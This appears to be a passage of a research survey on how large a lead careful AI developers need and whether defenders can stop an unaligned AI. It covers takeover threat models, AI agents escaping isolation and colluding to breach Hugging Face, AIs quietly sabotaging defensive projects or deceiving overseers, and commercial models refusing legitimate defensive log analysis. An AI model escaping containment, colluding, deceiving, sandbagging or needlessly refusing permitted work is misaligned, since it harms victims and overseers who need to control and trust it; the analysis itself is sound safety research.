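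Under the agreement, companies would publish their research methods, and other companies and countries would be free to catch up, so the ten years are not a lead. The careful developers would give up much of their advantage in exchange for rivals that move slowly and in the open. In the mid-2030s everyone would pause development once AIs were about as good as the best human experts, and use those AIs for alignment research inside closely guarded data centres.

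If the agreement collapsed, the careful developers would face a new race with little lead over their rivals. The world would also have more chips by then, perhaps ten or a hundred times as many, so takeoff would be faster than if nobody had waited. The AI Futures Project therefore wants the parties, if the agreement breaks down, to destroy the data centres built since it was made.

In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Scott Alexander, who helped write part of the scenario, gives three reasons why the delay is about a decade and not fifty years. Agreements between hostile powers tend to fail. The American and Russian nuclear arms treaties lasted for decades, but the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. Better chips and algorithms would also eventually let someone train a dangerous AI on equipment small enough to hide. Finally, a longer delay would leave people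 exposed for longer to other dangers, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics, that aligned AI might reduce.

The remaining limit is a secret project. The AI Futures Project estimates that inspectors could locate 98.5% of existing chips, so a country that hid the rest would have about one chip for every 66 it had declared. It calculates that a secret project with so few chips would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion that gave it a decisive advantage, and it puts the chance of a secret project winning in its scenario at less than 10%. A reader objected that China might gain from the deal even if its secret project failed, because the deal would slow America down.

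All four limits are reasons not to take much longer than a decade, but they aren't evidence that a decade is long enough for alignment. The plan lets the pause at expert-level AI continue if alignment is still unsolved, though every extra year makes a breakdown or a successful secret project more likely.

Critics of the announcement by the AI Futures Project doubted that the agreement could gain ten years. One commenter feared that researchers who could publish freely would find an algorithm efficient enough to make a dangerous AI possible on modest hardware, in which case watching the large data centres would not help much. A member of the project answered that banning researchers from sharing ideas might slow progress but would also make it harder for the public to judge whether an AI was safe. Another critic preferred to heavily restrict the supply of chips while letting algorithms improve,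 and thought this could often gain 15 to 30 years on its own.

Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15% even if the world adopts the plan. That is about twice Greenblatt's 7% for a similar plan, though "total catastrophe" may cover more than an AI takeover. The project gives only a 5% to 20% chance that anything like the plan will happen, and overall Kokotajlo expects that people will not solve these problems in time.

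### An extra year or two

In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei asked for a shorter delay, to gain "an extra year or two". He called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination within the industry on the speed of progress, and cooperation between countries. The extra time is close to what would be available under Greenblatt's Plan B, but Amodei wanted the leading developers to slow down together. If they all slowed equally, each would have more time for safety and none would fall behind the others.

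The Institute for Progress reports that over 1,300 employees of leading AI companies had already asked the American government in July to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. According to Fudan University, Anthropic had argued earlier in the year that in any pause, well-resourced laboratories in several countries should stop together, under the same conditions and with effective verification. In practice, both the United States and China would have to take part.

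A year-long pause is more useful if every developer takes it than if one company does so alone. A company that is six months ahead and pauses alone for a year ends up six months behind. If every developer pauses, the company keeps its six-month lead and gains a year for safety work. But if one reckless developer stays out of a joint slowdown, the lead over that developer shrinks each month, so the gain depends on how many developers join.

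### Whether such a lead is enough

These figures range from almost no time to ten years. Most of them describe how much time a developer might have, or how much time governments might be persuaded to provide, rather than how large a lead is needed to contain an unaligned AI.

| Source | Time | Where the figure comes from | Danger that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky, 2022 | More than 6 months, less than 2 years | Assumed, to set up a scenario | Serious enough to plan for last-resort measures |
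| Aschenbrenner, 2024 | Years, not months | A margin he recommends | An intelligence explosion could still go badly wrong |
| Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2025 | 3 to 9 months | Assumed, in a story | Extinction in one ending, rule by a committee in the other |
| Greenblatt, 2025 | Almost none to about 10 years | What each level of political will would provide | 75% down to 7% risk of takeover |
| Greenblatt and Larsen, 2026 | 1 to 12 months | Assumed, to plan for limited resources | Takeover is arguably the most likely outcome |
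| AI Futures Project, 2026 | About 10 years | How long an agreement could safely last | Roughly 15% risk of catastrophe |
| Amodei, 2026 | An extra 1 to 2 years | A delay he asks developers to accept | Depends on who joins |

To derive a required lead, someone would have to estimate how long each task takes and add up the times. The earlier formula gives a minimum lead of *d* + *sP*, where *d* is the one-off delay for alignment, *s* the continuing slowdown and *P* the length of the danger. Suppose the danger lasts two years and safety work slows the developer by 10%. If alignment takes three months, the developer needs a lead of at least 5.4 months. If it takes a year, the minimum is 14.4 months, which is more than Greenblatt and Larsen's roadmap allows but within Karnofsky's range. If it takes five years, every lead in this group of estimates is far too short.

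The answer therefore depends mostly on *d*, about which there is little evidence. Kokotajlo's guess of more than a year rests on the general observation that hard problems take a long time and on the danger of hidden failures. Anyone more hopeful has to believe that AIs will do most of the work very quickly and that people can trust the results before they have fully solved alignment. A developer might do years of alignment work in a few months if it got trustworthy AI researchers early, but could waste a two-year lead if it never got them.

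Aschenbrenner comes closest to arguing that a lead of this size would be enough, since he considers the problem solvable and a healthy lead decisive. Even he asks for a lead of years, along with much tighter security and a national project. The slowdown ending of *AI 2027* depicts a success, but Kokotajlo, one of its authors, thinks a few months probably won't be enough. Karnofsky offers priorities for a company that happens to have the time. Greenblatt and Larsen claim that a careful leader with a few months would improve the odds, but not that such a lead would be enough.

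## Whether defenders can hold against an AI already loose

Even if careful developers use their lead well, a reckless one might still deploy an unaligned AI. The careful developers would then need working defences, and the lead required to prepare them depends on the offence-defence balance.

### Why good AIs might not stop a bad one

Byrnes (2022) argues in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* that in many scenarios powerful AGIs on humanity's side would fail to stop one that was out of control. One reason is that attacking can be easier than defending. An AI trying to black out a country can look for the weakest point in the power grid, while the defenders must protect every point it might choose, and they may lack the resources to do so even if their AI is as capable as the attacking one.

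Byrnes also thinks people may not trust good AGIs enough. Suppose an aligned AI warns its owners that a hostile AI is spreading through hospital computers, and asks permission to shut them down. The owners can't easily tell whether the warning is sound or whether their own AI is unaligned and wants control of the hospitals. They would be right to check, but checking takes time. If the hostile AI doubled the number of computers it controlled every day, it would control 128 times as many after a week of checking.

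Even owners who trust their AI must obey the law. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* notes that an unaligned AI can hack into servers, spend stolen money and manipulate people, while an aligned AI acts for people and companies who would be liable if it did the same. A private security company can protect its clients' computers but has few legal options beyond them. The police have wider powers, but only inside their own country and only after somebody breaks a law, so they might be powerless against an AI that gained control by persuasion alone. An army can act abroad but risks starting a war. Governments could relax these rules for defensive AIs, but a powerful AI with permission to break into private computers would also be dangerous.

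Byrnes thinks that better cybersecurity, global coordination and a more resilient society are unlikely to solve these problems. One reason to share his doubt is what *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* calls the "single domain theorem". If victory in one domain, such as biological weapons, is enough for a takeover, then an attacker that wins there defeats the whole defence, however strong the rest is. This is true almost by definition, so the dispute is over whether victory in any single domain would be enough.

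The usual answer is to use several imperfect layers of defence, so that one catches what another misses. If four independent layers each stop half of all attacks, only about 6% get through. But an attacker that makes one such attempt in each of three domains has about an 18% chance of succeeding at least once, and a patient attacker can try again. Layers can also fail together, for example if the same faulty AI runs all of them.

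### The extreme options

If ordinary defences won't work, Byrnes sees three extreme options. One is to forcibly prevent anyone from building AGI, through a pivotal act or an enforced worldwide halt. Careful developers would have to bring this about before a reckless one finished its AI.

People could instead rely on a friendly AGI that isn't *corrigible*, meaning that it wouldn't necessarily let humans correct it or shut it down. Such an AI could respond to an attack without waiting for permission, which could save a week in a crisis. But if its aims were slightly wrong, people might be unable to fix them afterwards, so its developer would need to be far more certain of having aligned it. Reaching that certainty could take many more months of lead.

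The remaining option is to build a huge defence system against all AGIs after one has caused a catastrophe. Survivors might accept measures that people would reject today. But the catastrophe would have to leave enough people and industry to build the system, and no lead guarantees that it would.

Byrnes doubts that anyone will carry out these measures successfully, even where they are technically possible. It is hard to build AGIs that are both safe and powerful enough, responsible people are reluctant to use them aggressively, and an imperfect attempt could be disastrous.

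His worry about trust is the easiest to answer. Governments can decide in advance what a defensive AI may do in an emergency and who can authorise it. Doing this before anyone has a dangerous AI uses up none of the lead. Lawful defenders also have some advantages over an AI in hiding, and *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* mentions money, staff, public credibility and help from the authorities.

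Christiano's hope that aligned AIs will take the profitable work first is a weaker answer, because law-abiding AIs would leave theft, which can be very profitable, to unaligned ones. An unaligned AI also might not need much money to seize power.

The claim that attack is easier than defence is harder to assess, because the balance can change as both sides grow stronger.

### When more effort favours the defender

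People often express the offence-defence balance as a single ratio. If an attacker must spend $3 million to overcome $1 million of defences, the ratio is three to one. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, point out that this assumes the ratio is the same at every level of spending, so that $6 million would be just enough to overcome $2 million. They think it often changes as spending grows. If a wall covers only half a border, for example, doubling its length makes it much more than twice as effective, because attackers can no longer go round it.

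They find a similar effect in software. Attackers prize *zero days*, flaws that the software's developers and users don't know about. In a simple model, both sides search for flaws at random, and an attacker can't use any flaw that the defender has also found. The expected number of zero days is then:

flaws the attacker finds × share of all flaws the defender has missed

Garfinkel and Dafoe illustrate this with a system that has ten flaws. The last column below applies their formula to an attacker that finds flaws twice as fast as the defender, until it has found all ten.

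| Flaws the defender finds | Zero days if the attacker finds as many | Zero days if the attacker finds twice as many |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 1.8 |
| 3 | 2.1 | 4.2 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 5 |
| 7 | 2.1 | 3 |
| 9 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 |

At first, the attacker and defender mostly find different flaws, so more searching by both gives the attacker more flaws to exploit. Later, the defender has found most of them, and further searching helps the defender. Once the defender has found all ten flaws, a better attacker has no advantage left.

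A lead lets defenders get through much of the dangerous period before the attacker starts. In a hypothetical extension of the model, a system has 100 flaws and each side's AI finds ten a month. The defenders start either at the same time as the attacker or six months earlier, and they repair each flaw immediately or take three months to do so.

| Lead | Time to repair a flaw | Most zero days at any one time | Months until none remain |
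|---|---|---|---|
| None | Immediate | 25 | 10 |
| None | 3 months | 42 | 13 |
| 6 months | Immediate | 4 | 4 |
| 6 months | 3 months | 12 | 7 |

A six-month lead greatly reduces the danger, but slow repairs use up half of that lead. Even in the most favourable case, the attacker has some zero days for four months, and it may need only one. To prevent this, defenders would have to finish their repairs before the attacker starts, which would take a lead of ten months with immediate repairs and thirteen with slow ones.

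In real systems, developers keep adding code, which brings new flaws, so defenders have to find flaws faster than new ones appear. But if both sides use similar tools, they may tend to find the same flaws, which helps the defender. Garfinkel and Dafoe therefore think the short-term effect of automated searching is ambiguous, but expect defence to win if the tools become good enough to find a large majority of flaws. That may not hold against an AI much more capable than the defender's, which could find kinds of flaw that the defender's can't recognise.

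The same shift towards defence can occur in other kinds of conflict if defenders can cover every route of attack and full cover is enough to stop an attack on each route. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that missile defence meets the first condition. Suppose each interceptor has a 90% chance of destroying its target. If an attacker fires ten missiles and the defender fires ten interceptors, one missile gets through on average. If each side fires a thousand, a hundred get through. Defenders can't just keep adding interceptors, because the interceptors would get in one another's way. Defensive drones might do better, since they can hover and coordinate their movements, but that is far from certain.

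Garfinkel and Dafoe leave to future research any attacks that use pathogens or deceive people. Both would be obvious methods for an unaligned AI, so we can't tell from their result whether defenders could hold against such an AI.

### Adapting before a dangerous AI spreads

Defenders can also reduce the damage from attacks they fail to block. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes three ways society could reduce the harm from AI without changing which AIs exist or who has them. People can *avoid* harmful uses by making them harder or more costly, *defend* against those that still occur, and *remedy* the damage when defence fails.

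For a terrorist cyberattack on a power grid, avoidance includes detecting intruders early and prosecuting terrorists across borders. Defence includes using AI to find and fix security holes, and sharing warnings so that others can prepare. Remedies include backup power for hospitals and practised plans for restarting the grid.

These measures suit human misuse better than an AI that is already loose. An unaligned AI has no reason to fear the threat of prison, which may deter a terrorist. Remedies help only if enough people survive to carry them out. Bernardi and colleagues' example of lost control is also gradual, with companies, governments and armies handing more and more decisions to AIs. They suggest requiring human oversight of important decisions and removing harmful AIs from critical roles. An AI that had already copied itself to hidden computers would be much harder to remove.

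Adaptation takes time because people must identify a risk, choose a response, put it into practice and check that it works. Bernardi and colleagues note that society took decades to introduce measures against smoking after the harm became widely understood. They worry that AI will create problems faster than institutions can respond, and that some of the damage could be irreversible.

Defenders have the time between the arrival of the first dangerous AI and its spread to people who will misuse it or lose control of it. In that time, careful developers can use the most advanced AI to protect everyone else, for example by repairing flaws before less advanced, widely available AIs can exploit them. They can delay the spread by giving access to a few users first and then gradually to others.

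As training costs fall, more developers can afford to build a dangerous AI, so society has limited time to prepare. Bernardi and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation to train GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, cost at least $4.6 million in 2020. Two years later, the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. If costs always fell at this rate, a dangerous AI that first cost $1 billion to train would cost $100 million after two years and $10 million after four. Society would therefore have four years to prepare for developers who could spend only $10 million.

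The delay can also be much shorter. Thieves who copy the AI's weights don't have to wait for training to become cheaper. If the first dangerous AI belongs to a reckless developer and is unaligned, there is no delay, and only defences built earlier can help.

### Software and the attack on Hugging Face

If both sides have equally capable AI, software defenders should have the advantage in the long run, though attackers may have it at first. A well-staffed technology company can repair its systems within days. Hospitals and water companies may need months or years, because they often depend on old equipment that they can't easily update or switch off.

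The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 gives some real-world evidence. Researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, spent six days at OpenAI investigating it. InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026) reports that roughly 700 of OpenAI's agents were involved. OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated from one another, but they found a way to communicate and pursued goals that none could have achieved alone. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) reports that earlier attackers had used AI for individual tasks such as writing phishing emails, whereas Hugging Face said AI agents carried out this attack from start to finish.

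The intrusion lasted from 11 to 13 July, Hugging Face's co-founder Thomas Wolf told Reuters in a report carried by The Straits Times as *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July and said it had detected it earlier that week, so it took roughly two to five days to notice. OpenAI took longer to discover that it was responsible. Its staff found the evidence in their own logs on 18 or 19 July, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI AI agent hacked Hugging Face, went undetected for days*. That was nine or ten days after an agent first tried to leave its test environment. OpenAI said the Reuters report contained several inaccuracies but did not identify them.

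Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes a fairly successful recovery. AI helped the company notice the intrusion and analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours rather than the usual days. The attackers had reached some internal data and credentials, but Hugging Face found no sign that they had tampered with its public models or the software it distributes. By 16 July it had fixed the original vulnerability, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the affected credentials.

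The commercial AI models that Hugging Face first tried would not analyse records of the attack, because their safety filters couldn't distinguish a defender from an attacker. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, whose weights are public, and ran it on its own computers. This is a small real-life case of defenders obeying limits that the attackers had escaped. The limits came from company policy, not the law, and a defender can get round them by having a suitable model ready before an attack. Public weights can help others catch up with a careful developer, but here they helped a victim defend itself.

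The incident supports the hope that defenders with AI can recover quickly from an AI attack, but gives less support to the hope that they can keep an attacker out. OpenAI was in the best position to stop its agents, but did not know for about a week that they were behind the attack. A far stronger AI could do irreversible damage in that time, and it might erase or falsify records like those Hugging Face relied on. Most potential victims also have fewer AI experts than Hugging Face.

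The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced AI, ran a test on the live internet in which the maintainer of a software project rejected malicious code from an AI. An attentive person can therefore stop an attack that needs their approval. But a more capable AI might write malicious code that looks harmless even to an expert, or approach many projects at once. If maintainers rejected 99% of such code, an AI that approached a thousand projects would still get its code into about ten.

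### Biology

If attackers and defenders have equally capable AI, attackers probably have the advantage in biology. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* rates the present balance as strongly favouring offence and predicts that advanced AI will make new pathogens quicker to create, though it calls its ratings speculative. Defenders can use AI to design vaccines and treatments, but they still have to test, manufacture and distribute them.

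During the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers designed one of the vaccines within days of seeing the virus's genome, but the first mass vaccinations in Western countries began about eleven months later. Even instant design would have saved very little of that time. A twelve-month lead doesn't solve the problem either, because defenders can't make a vaccine for a pathogen they haven't seen.

Defenders would need to use the lead to prepare measures that work against many pathogens, such as monitoring for new diseases, factories that can quickly switch to a new vaccine, and checks on orders for DNA. Such checks could block the mail-order attack that Yudkowsky imagines. Companies could introduce them much sooner than anyone could build the factories, but every supplier would have to take part, and an AI with its own laboratory could avoid them.

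A randomised trial with 153 participants gives some evidence about how much AI helps attackers. It tested whether AI models from mid-2025 improved novices' performance in laboratory biology, and found no significant benefit on its main measure. This is mildly reassuring about those models, since a very large benefit would probably have shown up.

A trial of that size could easily have missed a smaller benefit. Suppose 5% of novices can complete a difficult laboratory task without AI, and AI doubles this to 10%. A trial would need more than 400 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Newer models may also help more than those from mid-2025 did. Most importantly, the trial tested whether AI could help inexperienced people, while a far stronger unaligned AI might hire or deceive experts, or direct laboratory robots. The trial also did not test any defence, so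 even a completely reliable null result would not show whether a vaccine or a monitoring system could cope with an attack.

### Persuasion

It is less clear whether attackers or defenders gain more in persuasion when both have equally capable AI. An aligned AI can warn people about a lie as quickly as a hostile one can invent it, but people must decide which AI to believe. The hostile AI can tell each person a different story and needs to win over only a few people with access to something important. Defenders also have no fixed list of human weaknesses to find and repair, so the shift towards defence that Garfinkel and Dafoe found in software may never happen in persuasion.

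Bernardi and colleagues suggest several defences against AI-generated election propaganda, including public awareness campaigns, tools that detect AI-generated material, and records of where a photograph came from and how it was edited. A platform could install a detection tool fairly quickly, but teaching a whole population to be more sceptical would probably take years. Too much scepticism could also let politicians dismiss genuine evidence against them as fake. In an extreme case, a government could rerun a manipulated election, but only if the manipulators had not already taken control of the government.

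Organisations can protect themselves faster by making it less useful to deceive one person. Bernardi and colleagues recommend that companies let very few staff see sensitive information, and only with their co-workers' approval. A careful developer could apply the same rule to its model weights within weeks, well before it had a dangerous AI to protect. An attacker would then have to deceive several people. If each had an independent 10% chance of being fooled, requiring three approvals would cut the attacker's chance from one in ten to one in a thousand. A very persuasive AI would weaken this protection considerably. If it could fool each person half the time, it would get all three approvals in one attempt in eight.

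## The view that many defenders need little or no lead

Some writers propose a *multipolar defence*, in which many people, companies and governments would each have capable AI and be able to resist an attack. This would protect the world much as a rule requiring several approvals protects a company. If it works, careful developers don't need to be far ahead of a reckless one, because they and everyone they equip outnumber it.

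### Share of resources instead of months

Under Christiano's strategy-stealing assumption, having many defenders could substitute for a lead. Suppose humans control 99% of the world's resources and an unaligned AI controls 1%. The humans divide into 99 groups, each with the same resources as the AI, and every group copies the AI's strategy for gaining influence. None of the hundred players has an advantage, so each should end up with about 1% of the influence over the future, which leaves humans with 99%. Christiano credits this argument to Jessica Taylor.

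Many strategies are easy to copy. If the unaligned AI gets rich by trading shares, an aligned AI can trade the same way and pay the profits to its owner. Humans don't yet know what they want in the very long run, so Christiano suggests they collect "flexible" influence, such as money, and decide later how to use it. Copying works better for a majority than for a minority. For example, an AI that deals only with parties who share its aims gains little if few parties share them.

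This calculation doesn't include when each side started. Christiano thinks delay itself matters little, because it might postpone settling space by decades, while the stars change over far longer periods. A lead helps only if it gives the careful side a larger share of the resources.

More defenders can have the same effect as a longer lead. In a hypothetical race where every developer's resources double once a year, a single careful developer needs a lead of more than six and a half years, or 6.6 doublings, to have 99 times the resources of a reckless one. But 99 careful developers who start on the same day as the reckless one have 99 times its resources between them.

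The difficulty is getting 99 careful developers for every reckless one. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, commented that humans who had solved alignment, held 99% of resources and didn't fight each other would probably keep their share, but he was less sure how they would get that share in the first place. He usually worries about developers who fail to solve alignment and deploy their AI anyway, and he expects unaligned AIs to get most of the resources in that case. He could imagine humans holding 99% if takeoff were gradual, many developers took part and alignment was mostly solved, so that only a few unaligned AIs appeared, through accident or malice.

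### How the assumption can fail

Christiano lists eleven ways the assumption could fail and considers alignment the most important. If people can build very capable AIs but can't control the AIs' goals, building one is a good strategy for anyone whose goals happen to match the AI's, but people with other goals can't copy that strategy.

Other failures could occur even if alignment were solved:

- **Fragile humans.** An AI that cares only about making paperclips can threaten to release a plague. Humans can't make the same threat, because a plague doesn't harm software, although machines also depend on infrastructure that humans could attack.
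- **Manipulation.** If an aligned AI does whatever its owner wants, an enemy can redirect it by changing the owner's mind. The owner could refuse to talk to almost anyone, but few people would accept such a life.
- **Threats.** A party with 1% of the resources might threaten to destroy the world unless it gets half. The majority can't copy this if it wants the world to survive.
- **Coordination.** AIs with aims that are easy to write down may agree on a compromise and act as one, while humans argue. Christiano thinks voting, lotteries and other arrangements would largely deal with this.
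- **Spending.** If the AI devotes everything to gaining long-run influence and humans devote only a tenth of what they have, the AI's share rises from 1% to about 9%.

He worries less about some of the others, such as future generations' values drifting from ours. He concludes that the assumption isn't strictly true but is close enough for people to act as if it were. He also points out that a large majority can stop a dangerous minority instead of having to copy it.

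But whether the majority can stop the minority depends on the offence-defence balance. The arithmetic describes how influence is divided among players who survive, so it doesn't apply if 1% of the world's resources is enough to kill everyone. Using it to argue against the need for a long lead requires showing that such an attack would fail.

Wei Dai, another commenter, doubted that people could copy a superhuman strategy while staying in charge of their own AI. Christiano replied that if an owner sees that a rival's AI is gathering more useful resources, the owner's AI can gather the same ones. Dai compared this to chess against a superhuman program, where you may know that your opponent has the better position but can't improve yours unless you let your own program choose every move. An owner who did that with an AI would be relying on it completely, which Byrnes thinks people will be reluctant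 to do.

In a poll attached to Christiano's post, 23 readers estimated the probability that the assumption is a good enough approximation to act on. The median was 28%. Kokotajlo gave 21% and Byrnes 20%, and only four readers thought it more likely than not. The sample was small and self-selected, but the respondents had read the argument.

### Buterin's answer to *AI 2027*

Buterin asks whether a powerful unaligned AI could wipe out humanity. In the ending of *AI 2027* in which everyone dies, an AI called Consensus-1 secretly infects nearly everyone with a dozen engineered pathogens, triggers them with a chemical spray and sends drones after the survivors. Buterin objects that only the attacker's capabilities seem to have improved. By the scenario's account, medicine should be able to cure cancer and even ageing by 2029, yet people in 2030 can't detect or resist a virus much better than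 they can today.

He would give them three layers of protection against disease. Ventilation, filters and ultraviolet lamps would clean the air indoors. People would learn within hours that they were infected through automatic tests, which would also look for unknown viruses. New treatments would strengthen the immune system. He roughly guesses that these could reduce transmission by factors of 4, 3 and 1.5, or 18 altogether. A disease in which each patient infects fifteen others would then infect fewer than one, and the outbreak would die out.

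All three layers have to work for this to happen. If a pathogen escaped the tests, the other two would reduce transmission only sixfold, each patient would infect 2.5 others, and the outbreak would grow. The lamps and filters would also have to be in most buildings. Buterin thinks that if the strongest AI could cover the world's forests and fields with factories by 2030, the second strongest could install some sensors and lamps by then.

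He admits that these measures wouldn't stop tiny killer drones or "mirror life", organisms built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary living things. He doubts that either could kill everyone suddenly, and thinks it is clearer how to defend against them. He also doesn't need the defence to succeed completely, because an AI that already had great power would risk losing it in a failed attack. A high chance of even partial failure might therefore deter it. Deterrence would be weaker against an AI that expected humans to shut it down and had nothing to lose.

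Like Garfinkel and Dafoe, Buterin expects good bug-finding tools to favour defenders in the end. He cites a falling trend in bugs per thousand lines of code, but this carries little weight because it comes from a survey compiled by an AI tool. His better argument starts from the *AI 2027* scenario, in which a hundred million superintelligent copies think 2,400 times as fast as humans. If they can't secure the few systems that keep people alive, he says, superintelligence is much weaker than *AI 2027* claims. This argument assumes that the copies, or others nearly as good, are working for the defenders.

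Buterin wants people to have a loyal AI running on their own devices to protect them from persuasion. A Taiwanese app already checks suspicious messages on the user's phone, and a better version could point out manipulation as it happened. A person facing a superhuman persuader would then have help from an AI that was only slightly less capable. Buterin doubts that everyone could have such a helper in time. But if the important decisions all fell within one election cycle, it might be enough to protect the politicians, civil servants and programmers who made them.

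His defence depends on three conditions. Local authorities that Consensus-1 doesn't control must run physical security, including protection against drones and disease. The AI must be unable to hack all their defences at once. And it mustn't control information so thoroughly that nobody wants to build defences. To meet these conditions, he wants governments to use locally developed and open-source technology, avoid depending on one large supplier, and make critical hardware in ways that let others verify it.

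Buterin also considers a long lead dangerous. He thinks defence becomes unrealistic when one developer gets far ahead, because nobody else could resist that developer's AI if it turned out to be unaligned. Aschenbrenner wants the United States to have a healthy lead as a margin for safety, but Buterin fears that a well-intentioned leader would leave the world unprotected against the leader's mistakes. He is therefore wary of racing to beat China and of opposing models with public weights.

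He would still prefer superintelligence to arrive in ten years rather than three, and in thirty rather than ten. He suggests that a treaty on the most advanced hardware might be the least intrusive way to slow it down. In his view, defenders can do without a lead over their rivals, but they need years to install sensors, replace insecure software and build loyal AIs.

His later statements are similar. In February, Coinspeaker (2026) reported that he had warned against the "unchecked speed" of AGI development and wanted Ethereum to help steer AI towards decentralised results that people can verify. In May, Buterin, Dew and Pande (2026) discussed "sanctuary technology", which protects people and helps them coordinate without taking away their freedom, in *Vitalik Buterin on Human Agency in the AI Era*.

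### Who builds the defences

Kokotajlo accepts that a company with an aligned superintelligence could build defences like Buterin's quickly enough. But in the scenario every superintelligence is unaligned, and people can't have loyal AIs on their phones because nobody has learned how to make an AI loyal. He suggests that the first superintelligences could have used their lead to prevent rivals, by arranging mergers or by selling better products.

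Abram Demski, another alignment researcher, pointed out in the same thread that in this world the defences would also come from AI, and that all the best AIs would belong to one coalition. If air filters or bug-finding tools would hinder a takeover, those AIs could fail to develop them, or could supply versions that didn't work.

Davidson replied that such sabotage might expose the AIs. Their developer could ask an AI for the fifty most promising defensive projects and get a separate list from human experts. If the experts thought of an excellent project that the AI had left out, the developer would have some evidence that the AI was holding back and could train it not to.

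Kokotajlo expected the AI to get away with neglecting only the defensive projects that threatened its plans. It could work impressively on dozens of others, and staff wouldn't agree on whether the neglect proved anything. He compared this to OpenAI, which in his view isn't doing what outside experts would most want it to do to prevent a concentration of power. Few people treat this as proof of bad intentions, because they disagree about what a responsible company would do.

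Lukas Finnveden thought the comparison understated how much influence staff would have. If everyone at the company distrusted its AI, they would be more like the American government and most of civil society pressuring OpenAI together than like a few charities doing so. Kokotajlo agreed that this would be a different situation, since he had been imagining a few worried employees under leaders who trusted the AI. The dispute therefore depends partly on whether a developer's leaders become suspicious while they can still act. Lifland, a co-author of the scenario, thought it mattered more whether humans could learn to test an AI's alignment by 2028 than whether they could build an aligned human-level AI by then.

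Relying on several unaligned AIs to hold one another back would protect humanity poorly. Finnveden expects them to join forces against humanity and divide the gains. Another commenter suggested that one of three such AIs might help humans defeat the other two if humans offered it 80% of all future resources, instead of the third it could get by siding with the AIs. Thane Ruthenis answered that humans couldn't enforce such a deal, so the AI would break it once it no longer needed them.

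Yudkowsky, who hadn't yet read Buterin's essay, doubted that people would prepare defences even when they could. If defensive AI always stays ahead, he asked, why did nobody have an AI ready to talk people out of delusions that chatbots had encouraged? He added that even COVID-19 didn't lead governments to shut down research that makes viruses more dangerous. These are fair examples of neglect, though people prepare better in some areas than in others. Software companies look for flaws before attackers find them, and OpenAI's agents led to a repair in Brotli during the company's pause in 2026. Such companies have a more direct commercial reason to prepare than anyone has to put ultraviolet lamps in every school.

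Kokotajlo agreed with Buterin that a real takeover would probably be messier than the one in *AI 2027*, that later arrival would leave more room for defence, and that building one dominant AI isn't the only option. But he challenged Buterin to write his own version of the scenario, including who would build the loyal AIs and how they would come into use. He predicted that nobody would be able to build them until 2028, when the unaligned AIs might already be undermining anyone who tried.

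Demski concluded that Buterin's argument depends on a much more multipolar world than the one *AI 2027* projects. Even hundreds or thousands of leading companies might not make the world multipolar enough, because they would all train their AIs with similar methods on similar data.

### Resilience without a head start

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, also want to spread defences widely, but they expect a much less dangerous opponent. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that AI will change the economy over decades, as electricity did, while people stay in control. They consider superintelligence, as people usually describe it, an incoherent idea. They don't expect defenders to face an attack by something like Consensus-1, so they don't argue that defenders could survive one.

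Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk. They argue that an AI must prove reliable in less important decisions before an organisation lets it make important ones. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as fast as possible ignored traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, its makers would shut it down and redesign it. Such tests should catch an AI that follows instructions too literally. They offer less protection against Karnofsky's main worry, an AI that behaves well until nobody can stop it. Narayanan and Kapoor regard deception as an engineering problem, and note that to detect it, defenders can examine an AI's internals and use other AIs.

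Their advice about where to put defences doesn't depend on their forecast. Training a model to refuse bad requests won't stop all fraud, because a request for a persuasive email can look the same whether the sender wants to sell shoes or steal passwords. Email filters, safer browsers and staff training can stop a fraudulent message whoever wrote it. Better security at a power station would likewise help against both a human criminal and an unaligned AI.

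They call this approach resilience, the capacity of a system to cope with harm. They contrast it with nonproliferation, which tries to limit who can have powerful AI. A society that relies on such limits may have little other protection if thieves steal a model's weights. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore recommend measures that they expect to help however AI develops, such as early-warning systems, protection for whistleblowers, more technical expertise in government and better defences against known dangers.

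They also want to promote competition, see more models released openly and have several regulators instead of one. They admit that this could make a superintelligent AI harder to control, but they still cautiously recommend it and want governments to be ready to change course. A reader who takes the risk of unaligned superintelligence seriously could accept most of their programme but reject this part.

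The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a May 2026 reply to the journalist Derek Thompson, restates this position. It estimates that publicly available models are at most a few months behind the best ones, so restricting access can gain only a few months. It recommends using that time to find flaws in hospitals, schools and power grids, reward people who report them, and screen DNA orders. Restrictions on access would then serve the same purpose as a short lead.

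Narayanan and Kapoor draw on the history of automated tools for finding software flaws. These tools have long searched on a scale that no human could match, and anyone could download them. Defenders still did well, partly because they had better access to the systems they were testing. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that such transitions can hurt, as in the early years of internet attacks, when fifteen-year-olds could bring down major websites. They don't expect the transition to AI to be smooth by default, and they say governments have done too little to prepare.

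Their forecast of slow adoption creates a problem for their defence. Hospitals have to adopt AI before they can defend themselves with it, whereas an attacker, as they point out, doesn't have to wait for organisations to adopt it. The 2025 essay describes factories that took about forty years to benefit fully from electricity, and a tool for predicting sepsis that missed two thirds of cases when hospitals used it. If hospitals adopt defensive AI anywhere near as slowly, a few months' warning won't be enough for them.

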